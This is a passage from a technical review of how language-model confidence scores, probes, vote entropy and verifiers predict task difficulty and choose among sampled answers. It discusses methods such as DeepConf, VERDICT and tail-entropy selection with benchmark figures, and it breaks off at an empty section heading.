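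Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared average confidence with task difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that a model must fix by changing the code. An agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model attempted each of 492 issues 22 times, and a second language model, acting as a verifier, estimated the probability that each proposed fix was right. The average estimate for an issue had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in that share (0.59² is 0.35).

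The verifier's scores separated correct fixes from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79 when all issues were pooled, and 0.75 within issues. With 492 issues, at least 99.8% of the pooled pairs compare fixes for different issues, so the pooled figure almost entirely measures ranking across issues. The gap is only 0.04, so this verifier would be nearly as good at comparing two fixes for the same issue as two fixes for different issues.

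These scores come from a verifier that examines each finished fix, not from the agent's own confidence, and they require an extra model call for every attempt. The verifier was also more lenient on easy issues, which probably accounts for part of the 0.59. This leniency helps rank issues by difficulty, but it also lets through more wrong fixes on the easy ones. The figures show that a verifier's average score over several attempts can carry information about difficulty in software work, but they don't show whether the agent's own average confidence would.

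A model's own confidence may be much more useful for ranking problems by difficulty than for choosing among its answers to a single problem. AIME 2026 was one of the two sets on which entropy ranked problems best, but Giannone and colleagues found that submitting the lowest-entropy sample there was 11.6 points less accurate than taking a majority vote.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

A gate that uses average confidence has to draw the samples first. Giannone and colleagues estimate that generating 32 samples of about 6,000 tokens each takes 67 seconds per problem for their small model on one H100, a data-centre chip. Computing the entropy adds less than 1% to that time. If one sample would have been enough, almost all of the time is wasted.

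*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve a problem before it wrote anything. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations just after it had read the problem, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict success from them. They based the training labels on each model's own results, drawing 50 answers per problem from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with three levels of effort.

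On mathematics, the probes predicted whether a vote among five samples would be right, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 for three small Qwen models. The results below are for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy of the vote | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
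| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems. Some of this decline could be noise. At high effort, the vote was right on 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so a third of the average in the last row depends on two failures. But the decline also appeared on nearly 3,000 problems from the AMC, an easier American competition, where the rank correlation between the predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

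It is unclear whether the information was missing from the activations or only harder to extract. A more flexible, non-linear probe raised the AUROC at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76 in the first test, but its correlation in the second test was only 0.11. Long reasoning probably makes success depend more on what happens during the reasoning, which a probe can't measure before the model starts.

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on how students performed. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, far better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model differed more as the model reasoned more. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. This is a reason to be wary of using length to judge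 difficulty for stronger models, since a long answer may mean only that a person would have struggled. However, longer reasoning also went with a lower success rate in their data, so length was still informative.

The distinction between problems people rate as hard and problems the model gets wrong matters for a faster probe, described in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The probe was trained to separate the easiest from the hardest of the five levels that people had assigned to MATH problems, with no data on which problems the model gets wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, it took 144.6 seconds to set up once and 0.59 seconds per prediction. The prediction time is about a hundredth of what Giannone and colleagues estimate for 32 samples, although the models differ. The probe's scores rise with the human levels, but the paper doesn't report an AUROC for predicting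 the model's failures.

The reported number of samples falls sharply when the probe decides which problems get more than one. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of 6.7 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 69.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 8.7 samples and lost no accuracy. On 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, it needed 6.6 samples and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

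The probe accounts for only part of this saving in samples. On the problems it marked as hard, the method stopped sampling once more than half of the answers agreed, while two of the other methods continued until agreement reached 95%. The looser rule would have saved many samples even with a poor probe. A fair test would use the same stopping rule for every method.

Probes, like other scores based on internal activations, require access to the model's weights, and Lugoloobi and colleagues needed a separate probe for each model. Probes trained on the model's own results also require problems with known answers. For a company that runs an open model on many similar tasks, this setup takes little work and only has to be done once.

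### Outside mathematics and on stronger models

No one seems to have replicated the entropy ranking outside mathematics. Giannone and colleagues ran the same model on science questions and programming tasks, but report difficulty AUROCs only for the five mathematics sets. In the closest result, described earlier, Del and colleagues found that verbalised confidence averaged over eight samples also worked in the sciences and humanities, though less well than in mathematics. However, they measured whether the chosen answer was right, not how many of the samples were right.

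Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes on model activations to predict whether at least one of five samples would be correct on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The probes had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.91, with the highest figures for two small coding models that solved only about 15% of the problems. But a classifier that used only the words of the problem had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.86, so much of what the probes detected may have been the type of problem.

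A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck, which limits how well any confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* calculates this limit for Gemma-3-12B, which was right on 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond. If the model could solve some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it solved about 18%, because 0.181 + 0.819/4 is 0.386. Lucky guesses would then make up 53% of its correct answers, and no score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Even an otherwise perfect score would have an AUROC of only 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be close to the best possible on these questions, though it would be a poor result on a set with a much higher limit.

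Guessing also affects which tasks count as hard. A model that guesses among four options will get about eight of 32 samples right, so such a question would almost never count as hard if the limit is two correct samples. A replication on multiple-choice questions would have to set the limit relative to chance.

There is even less evidence on stronger models. Outsiders can't repeat the entropy test on commercial models that withhold token probabilities. They could ask for verbalised confidence on each of several samples and compare the average with the share of correct samples, but there seems to be no published test of this kind on a frontier model. The frontier-model tests in the previous section are related, but they compare confidence with whether an individual answer was right rather than with the share of correct samples.

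A confidence score taken from the end of a long chain of reasoning could be high even on hard problems, because by then the model has already settled on an answer. In an older experiment, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B at several points on competition mathematics problems, told the model that it had thought long enough, and sampled eight continuations from each point. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, and by the end they agreed almost completely, whether the final answer was right or wrong and at every level of difficulty. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how much the answers varied, not token entropy, and the eight continuations shared the same earlier reasoning, so they were not independent samples.

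## What does the spread across samples show?

Samples can differ in their confidence scores or in their answers, and averaging the scores hides both kinds of difference. Three samples that all answer 42, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, have the same average as three samples that answer 42, 36 and 17 with a score of 0.7 each. A rule for triggering extra verification that also uses spread therefore has to specify whether it measures the spread of the scores or of the answers.

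### Spread of scores

The variance of the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between answers + variance within answers

The between-answer part comes from differences between the average scores of distinct answers. The within-answer part comes from differences among samples that gave the same answer. Only the between-answer part can help choose an answer. Two samples that both answer 42 are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their scores doesn't reflect a difference in correctness.

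In the earlier arithmetic example, five samples answered 42 with an average score of 0.66, and three answered 36 with an average of 0.717. The overall average was 0.681. The variance between answers is [5 × (0.66 − 0.681)² + 3 × (0.717 − 0.681)²]/8, or about 0.0008, which is only about 6% of the total variance of 0.0125. Most of the rest comes from the single score of 0.95 for 36, so selecting an answer by confidence here depends mostly on noise.

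If every sample answering 42 had instead scored 0.60 and every sample answering 36 had scored 0.83, the level would be 0.69 and the standard deviation would still be 0.11, but all of the variance would lie between the answers. A gate that used only the level and the standard deviation would treat this case like the previous one, even though the scores here are consistently higher for 36 and previously barely differed between the answers.

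A large between-answer part doesn't mean that the scores favour the right answer. On the chip problem, eleven wrong samples had higher confidence scores than the only correct one. The between-answer part can also be large by chance when there are few samples. If the scores were shuffled at random among n samples with k distinct answers, the between-answer part would average (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the total. For eight samples and two answers, that average is 14%, which is more than the 6% in the example. With five distinct answers it would be 57%, and a builder could easily mistake noise for a useful signal.

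### Spread of answers

Vote entropy measures how scattered the answers are. It is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of samples that gave each answer, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Vote entropy does not necessarily rise as tasks get harder, and ten samples are enough to show this.

| Ten samples | Share correct | Vote entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | 100% | 0 |
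| 9 correct, 1 wrong | 90% | 0.325 |
| 4 correct, 3 with one wrong answer, 3 with another | 40% | 1.09 |
| 1 correct, 9 with different wrong answers | 10% | 2.30 |
| 1 correct, 9 with the same wrong answer | 10% | 0.325 |
| 10 with the same wrong answer | 0% | 0 |

A task that the model nearly always solves can have the same vote entropy as one that it nearly always gets wrong. Two tasks with one correct sample each can also be at opposite ends of the scale. The reason is clearer if we separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. If a share p of the samples is correct, then

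vote entropy = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × (entropy among the wrong answers)

For the 4-3-3 split, this gives 0.673 + 0.6 × 0.693, or 1.09. If all the wrong answers are the same, the last term is zero, so as the share of correct samples falls, vote entropy rises until half are correct and then drops back to zero. If the wrong answers are evenly scattered, it keeps rising until the correct answer is no more common than any one of the wrong ones. How well vote entropy tracks difficulty therefore depends on how often a model's wrong answers match.

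*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured this as the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. In the 4-3-3 split, the six wrong samples form 15 pairs, and six of those match, so the chance is 0.4. The paper tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. On the MATH problems, reasoning raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five question sets. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the result, because the chance also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems where both modes made at least two errors.

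Reasoning therefore makes low vote entropy less trustworthy on the problems a model gets wrong, but it also makes those problems rarer. On average, fewer than half of the samples were correct on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. Vote entropy remained a good overall predictor of correctness, with an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for the models tested, though a score that performs this well overall can still miss almost all errors of a particular kind.

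Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, found such a blind spot in two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked graduate-level science, medical and mixed-subject questions without showing the models the answer options, and drew five samples per question. They sorted the questions by whether the correct answer won the vote, appeared but lost, or never appeared. On the medical questions, the average margin was 0.97 when the correct answer won, 0.33 when it appeared but lost, and 0.79 when it never appeared. The formula predicts much the same fall and recovery when mistakes coincide.

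Vote entropy barely distinguished questions with no correct sample from questions the vote got right, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.61 across the six combinations of model and question set. It did much worse when the comparison was with questions where the correct answer appeared but lost the vote. The AUROC was then 0.06 to 0.21, because the questions with no correct sample nearly always looked more certain. This is partly due to how the groups are defined, since a question where the correct answer lost must have at least two answers, while one with no correct sample can be unanimous. The researchers also matched free-text answers to the options automatically, which probably put some questions in the wrong group. Verbalised confidence was better than vote entropy at separating questions with no correct sample from those the vote got right, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77.

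Answers are widely spread on the questions where a verifier can improve on the vote, which are those where the correct answer was sampled but outvoted. A wide spread is therefore a fairly good reason to check a task, but agreement is a weaker reason to skip the check, since the model may be repeating a mistake.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it in every sample, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, drew 15 more samples with some randomness, and used a language model trained to recognise entailment to check whether all 16 answers meant the same thing.

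The fewer samples a gate draws, the more unanimous errors it will have, like the ones that matched all three extra samples in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on general-knowledge and science questions. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's errors. If a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half. A gate based on agreement would then miss a larger fraction of the large model's errors, even though that model makes fewer errors overall.

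They also tested how well common scores detect each kind of error. One, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group, so a difference in wording alone doesn't count as disagreement. Another score came from probes on the models' internal activations, each trained on one question set and tested on the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

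| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Among scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but on self-consistent errors its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, near or below chance. This follows largely from the definition, because when all the samples mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is at its minimum, so no correct answer can score lower. The more informative result is that scores that don't measure agreement also got worse. Token probability was barely better than guessing, and even a probe with access to the model's activations lost much of its accuracy, which means that a model that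 repeats a mistake tends to look confident by other measures too.

The method in the last row of the table adds a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. The researchers trained another probe on the second model's activations and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. In a separate comparison on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe.

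### Do different models repeat the same mistakes?

A second model helps because its mistakes are often different. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This result comes from one pair of models. The Llama model is five times as large, so it probably answered many of those questions correctly.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. This is compatible with the lower figure because it leaves out questions that one of the models got right. If a second model is wrong on 16% of the questions that the first one gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats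 0.16 × 0.60, or 9.6%, of the first model's mistakes. A second model is therefore valuable mainly when it answers correctly where the first one doesn't. If both are likely to be wrong, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

More samples from the same model are unlikely to expose a repeated mistake, because a model with a stable preference for a wrong answer will usually produce the same wrong majority in a new batch. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly a model prefers each wrong answer to a question, using its other runs on that question. They simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared the simulated agreement on wrong answers with the real agreement. For five open models, the preferences accounted for essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, they accounted for 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on AIME problems. This difference may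 not be due to the models, because the GPT-4.1 data came from runs by many people, while the open models all followed one fixed procedure.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found similar repetition in GPT-4.1 when different people ran it independently. On graduate-level science questions, it was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of the questions and in at least one run on 50%. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When the author shuffled them on a small set of questions, only 56% of GPT-4.1's majority answers kept the same content. A gate for multiple-choice questions could shuffle the options between samples, so that a bias toward one position would produce disagreement. Shuffling wouldn't reveal a wrong answer that the model picks in every position.

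### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This training makes a model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeed, which could reduce the spread across samples by concentrating the model on a few ways of solving each problem.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Because a program can list every valid solution, they could measure what share of them a model finds. They compared an early and a late stage of training for two small Qwen2.5 models, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO.

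| Measure | PPO, early → late | GRPO, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 5.1% → 28.5% | 12.1% → 42.9% |
| Share of valid solutions found in 320 samples | 33.7% → 11.1% | 46.7% → 26.8% |
| Chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct | 59.6% → 38.5% | 75.0% → 62.1% |

Single samples became much more accurate, but each model found fewer of the valid solutions, and large batches of samples became less likely to contain a correct one. The models could still sometimes carry out the missing solutions. When the researchers supplied only a rarely used first number and operation, the late PPO model completed a valid solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint. So a model whose samples all take the same approach may still be able to use another.

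*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found narrowing on ordinary mathematics too. Across six problem sets, a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions were less varied after GRPO training than before, on all three measures used.

Both results concern the variety of solution methods, and a model that always uses one method can still give different final answers if it makes different mistakes. The comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off measures final answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both modes use the same trained weights. Reinforcement learning probably makes wrong answers coincide more often, but these experiments don't test that directly. Training doesn't always reduce variety, though. Zhou and Li found that a model trained on worked examples kept more than twice the share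 of valid solutions, and that Olmo 3, an open model trained in several stages, became more accurate without losing variety in its first steps.

### Does spread add anything to the level?

Even an imperfect measure of spread could be useful if it caught errors that the level missed. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that combines spread and level to check each step as a model reasons about an image. The scores come from three judges rather than repeated samples. The judges are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts, and each gives a score from 0 to 1. One checks the step against the image, one checks its logic, and one checks its relevance to the question.

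The method moves each judge's score towards the others' before measuring the spread. An adjusted score is

(average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × the judge's own score)/(1 + λ)

where λ sets how firmly the judge holds to its own score. It is 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. Dispersion is the average distance of the adjusted scores from their mean. A step passes if the mean is above 0.6 and the dispersion is below 0.1.

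Suppose the image, logic and relevance judges give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Solving the three equations together gives adjusted scores of about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean, 0.71, passes, but their distances from it are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.07. The average distance, or dispersion, is 0.11, which is too high, so the rule rejects the step. If all three judges give 0.7, the mean is 0.70, the dispersion is zero and the step passes. The original scores average 0.7 in both cases, so a gate based on their average alone would treat them the same.

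Sinha and colleagues recorded whether the reasoning containing each candidate step ended in a correct answer. These are the results for about 800 steps on 3DSRBench, a set of questions about the positions of objects in images.

| Mean score | Dispersion | Share of candidates | Led to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low (accepted) | 77.9% | 62% |
| High | High | 13.6% | 54% |
| Low | High | 4.1% | 27% |
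| All candidates | | 100% | 59% |

The most important comparison is between the two groups with a high mean, since a gate based on the mean would accept both. In these groups, steps with low dispersion led to a correct answer 8 percentage points more often. But the high-dispersion group has only 109 steps, so the standard error of the gap is about 5 points and the gap could be due to chance. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in the mean. Because no score can exceed 1, three scores that average 0.95 can't have a dispersion above 0.07, so the steps with the highest means always fall in the low-dispersion group.

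Accuracy on the full task is a better test. At each step, the model proposed three candidates, and the researchers compared several rules for choosing one. They averaged the results over six sets of image questions.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No checking | 66.3% |
| Pick the highest mean | 68.7% |
| Reject high variance, then pick the highest mean | 67.7% |
| VERDICT | 70.2% |

VERDICT did better than using the mean alone on all six sets, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Rejecting candidates simply because their scores had high variance did worse than using the mean alone. The researchers also applied VERDICT's two thresholds to the unadjusted scores on four of the sets, and this did no better than the mean on any of them. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adjustment shrinks the spread, which makes a limit of 0.1 stricter for unadjusted scores. Still, the benefit seems to depend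 on giving some judges' disagreement more weight than others'. Repeated samples from one model don't have different roles as the judges do, so this weighting has no obvious equivalent for them.

Dispersion also seems to work better as one factor in a ranking than as a strict filter. It detected steps that led to wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.66, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the variance of the original scores. On 3DSRBench, removing the filter and ranking every candidate by its mean minus its dispersion raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.3%, but on the three other sets with reported figures, the filter helped by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

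The closest evidence on repeated ratings from a single model comes from Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, who showed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their own reasoning and asked several times for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They measured the standard deviation of the ratings for each question and averaged it over each question set. They also tested how much the ratings added to a score that measures how close the reasoning comes in meaning to each possible answer.

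| Questions and model | Accuracy | Standard deviation of ratings (0–1 scale) | AUROC gained by adding the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 80.0% | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 72.5% | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| MedQA, Claude | 74.4% | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| MedQA, Gemini | 80.5% | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemini | 65.3% | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude | 50.8% | 0.127 | 0.006 |

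The researchers suggest that the ratings add most when they are stable and the model is already competent. Claude's results fit this well. Its ratings added most on MMLU-Pro, where they were most stable, and least on GPQA Diamond, where they varied most. Gemini's results don't fit, since its ratings on MMLU-Pro were the most stable of all but added little. With only six cases, the rank correlation of about −0.3 between the standard deviation and the gain could easily be due to chance.

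Ratings varied most on GPQA Diamond, where both models were least accurate, so unstable ratings may be linked to difficulty. But each row averages over a whole question set, and a gate has to work on individual questions. Within a set, the questions with unstable ratings could be no harder than the rest. Testing whether the spread of ratings is useful for a gate would require comparing questions with the same average rating to see whether the model is wrong more often on those where its ratings vary.

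## When does picking the most confident answer work?

Picking the most confident answer works only if correct samples tend to score higher than wrong ones on the same task. A score that ranks tasks well may still fail to separate correct samples from wrong ones within a task. Most tests of this method use scores built from token probabilities and compare the result with a majority vote over the same samples.

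### Self-certainty

Self-certainty averages a confidence figure over all the tokens in a sample. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, credit it to Kang and colleagues and define the confidence at position i as

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ ln Pᵢ(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens at that position. They use k = 20. The formula looks as if it should give a low number when the model is sure, but it does the opposite. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others in the top k get almost none, and the logarithms of those tiny probabilities are large negative numbers. With k = 2, the score compares with entropy as follows.

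| Probabilities of the two tokens | Token confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.056 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.001 |

Between the last two rows, entropy barely changes because it is already close to zero, while token confidence doubles. A sample with long stretches of near-certain text can therefore get a very high self-certainty, even if that text has little to do with the answer.

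### DeepConf

Fu and colleagues object to self-certainty mainly because averaging over a whole sample can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Their method, DeepConf, averages token confidence over overlapping windows of about 2,000 tokens. A sample's score can then be the confidence of its lowest window, the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence).

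DeepConf keeps the top 10% or the top 90% of samples by confidence score and takes a weighted vote among them, adding up the scores behind each answer. It doesn't simply submit the single most confident sample.

The researchers generated 4,096 samples per problem and repeatedly drew sets of 512 from them. These are some of the results with tail confidence.

| Model | Problems | Majority vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
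|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Keeping the top 10% beat a plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and problem set, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the worst loss, 4 points in the last row, to the model being overconfident on problems it gets wrong. Keeping 90% never did more than a point worse than the vote, but usually gained very little. Nearly all of the benefit comes from filtering. When the researchers kept every sample and only weighted the votes by self-certainty, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, probably because the samples' scores are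 too similar for the weights to matter.

DeepConf can also save compute by stopping low-confidence samples early. It first completes 16 samples and records the confidence of each sample's least confident window. The strict version sets the cutoff at the level reached by the top 10% of these samples, meaning the best one or two. It then stops any later sample as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the cutoff. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or after 512 samples.

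With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this method cut generated tokens by 85%, from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy went from 97.1% to 97.9%. On HMMT 2025, it cut tokens by 76% and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The baseline is a vote that always draws 512 samples, so some of the saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which a plain vote could also do.

### Tail entropy

Giannone and colleagues do submit a single sample, the one with the lowest entropy near its end. The length of the stretch they score depends on the whole set of samples:

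window = √(average length) / (average token entropy)

If the samples average 6,000 tokens in length and 0.3 in entropy, the window is 77.5/0.3, or about 258 tokens. The published code takes the last 258 tokens, although the paper's equation could be read as giving the position where the window starts. The code also keeps the window between 64 and 2,048 tokens. The score is the median entropy in the window, so a few uncertain tokens, such as punctuation, have little effect on it. To judge how hard a task is, the researchers use a longer window and the average instead of the median.

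The table compares this score with a majority vote over the same 32 samples from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The score uses the same settings throughout. The last column gives the coverage.

| Tasks | One sample | Majority vote | Lowest tail entropy | Any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.3% | 60.8% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
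| HMMT 2025 | 30.2% | 30.8% | 35.0% | 56.7% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |

Entropy selection beat a single sample on every set. Voting beat entropy selection by 5 to 12 points on AIME but trailed it by 4 to 5 points on HMMT. Giannone and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of correct samples. There are usually enough to win a vote on AIME, while on HMMT there are too few to form a majority, but one of them may still have the highest confidence.

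The way they counted votes may also have contributed. Their appendix says answers were matched as raw text, without converting equivalent forms. This does little harm on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but HMMT answers can be fractions or other expressions, so votes for the same answer can be split between 1/2 and 0.5. Voting gained only 0.6 points over a single sample on HMMT 2025 in this test, compared with 11 to 14 points for the three models in Fu and colleagues' test on the same competition. Those models are stronger, so the comparison is not conclusive. Matching by raw text also makes a vote on programs almost meaningless, since two correct programs are rarely identical.

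Voting on AIME and using entropy selection on HMMT isn't a general rule for those competitions, because the pattern didn't carry over to a second model either. With the small Gemma model gemma-4-E2B-it, the two methods tied on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Entropy selection scored higher than voting on AIME 2026 (56.7% vs. 50.0%) and much lower on HMMT 2026 (21.2% vs. 33.3%).

Giannone and colleagues also published a wider comparison that includes self-certainty and DeepConf, but its figures need more caution. For each confidence method, it reports the variant that did best on each problem set, a choice that requires knowing the answers. Majority vote has no variants, so it doesn't benefit from this selection. Entropy selection scores 64.2% on AIME 2026 in this comparison, 10 points more than with fixed settings.

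### Tasks without a single right answer

Confidence has a clearer advantage when answers can't be put to a vote. Giannone and colleagues tested entropy selection on a model that writes code for a three-dimensional part from a picture of it. Checking a design is slow because it requires building the shape and measuring how much of its volume overlaps with the correct one. Across 100 test problems, a random design scored about 0.39 out of 1 for overlap. The design with the lowest tail entropy scored 0.41 with two samples and 0.47 with 128. The best of the 128 scored 0.88, so entropy selection achieved only a small part of the possible gain, but it didn't require building any shapes.

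Entropy selection did slightly worse than a random sample on open-ended clinical answers. On 100 problems from HealthBench-Hard, where a judge model marks each response against criteria written by experts, the average score fell from 0.378 to 0.372. That drop of about 1.5% is small enough to be chance. A response can be confident in everything it includes and still miss half the criteria. The results varied by subject, rising from 0.371 to 0.410 on questions where the model needed to ask for more information and falling from 0.318 to 0.265 on emergency referrals.

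### Hard problems

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examines where confidence-based selection fails. Across all LiveCodeBench coding problems, correct programs from GPT-OSS-120B had higher average token confidence than wrong ones. On problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had the higher average, at 9.03 compared with 8.79 for correct ones.

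The reversal is slight. On these hard problems, average confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.50 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so it was almost useless for telling which programs were right. The result for the whole set is probably due largely to differences between problems, which pooling the samples hides.

Picking the most confident answer often did worse than picking a sample at random, which is about how well a score with no information should do. Kong and colleagues chose the sample with the highest self-certainty out of 64, and in seven of eight combinations of model and task set this was less accurate than a single sample. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, from 76.5% to 68.0%. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to two or three of them, but the gap to a majority vote with the same model, which reached 92.7%, is far bigger.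 The one clear success was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 47.8% to 54.9% on code.

The researchers examined how the failures depend on difficulty by sorting the LiveCodeBench problems into three equal groups based on how often a single sample was right. The table compares selection by average confidence with their own method.

| Model | Selection by | Easy | Medium | Hard |
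|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B | Average confidence | 99.9% | 58.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 80B | Kong and colleagues' score | 99.9% | 70.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Average confidence | 100.0% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Kong and colleagues' score | 99.1% | 88.6% | 17.2% |

Which sample one submits hardly matters on the easy problems and matters most on the medium ones, where a model's samples often include both right and wrong programs.

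### Penalising early confidence

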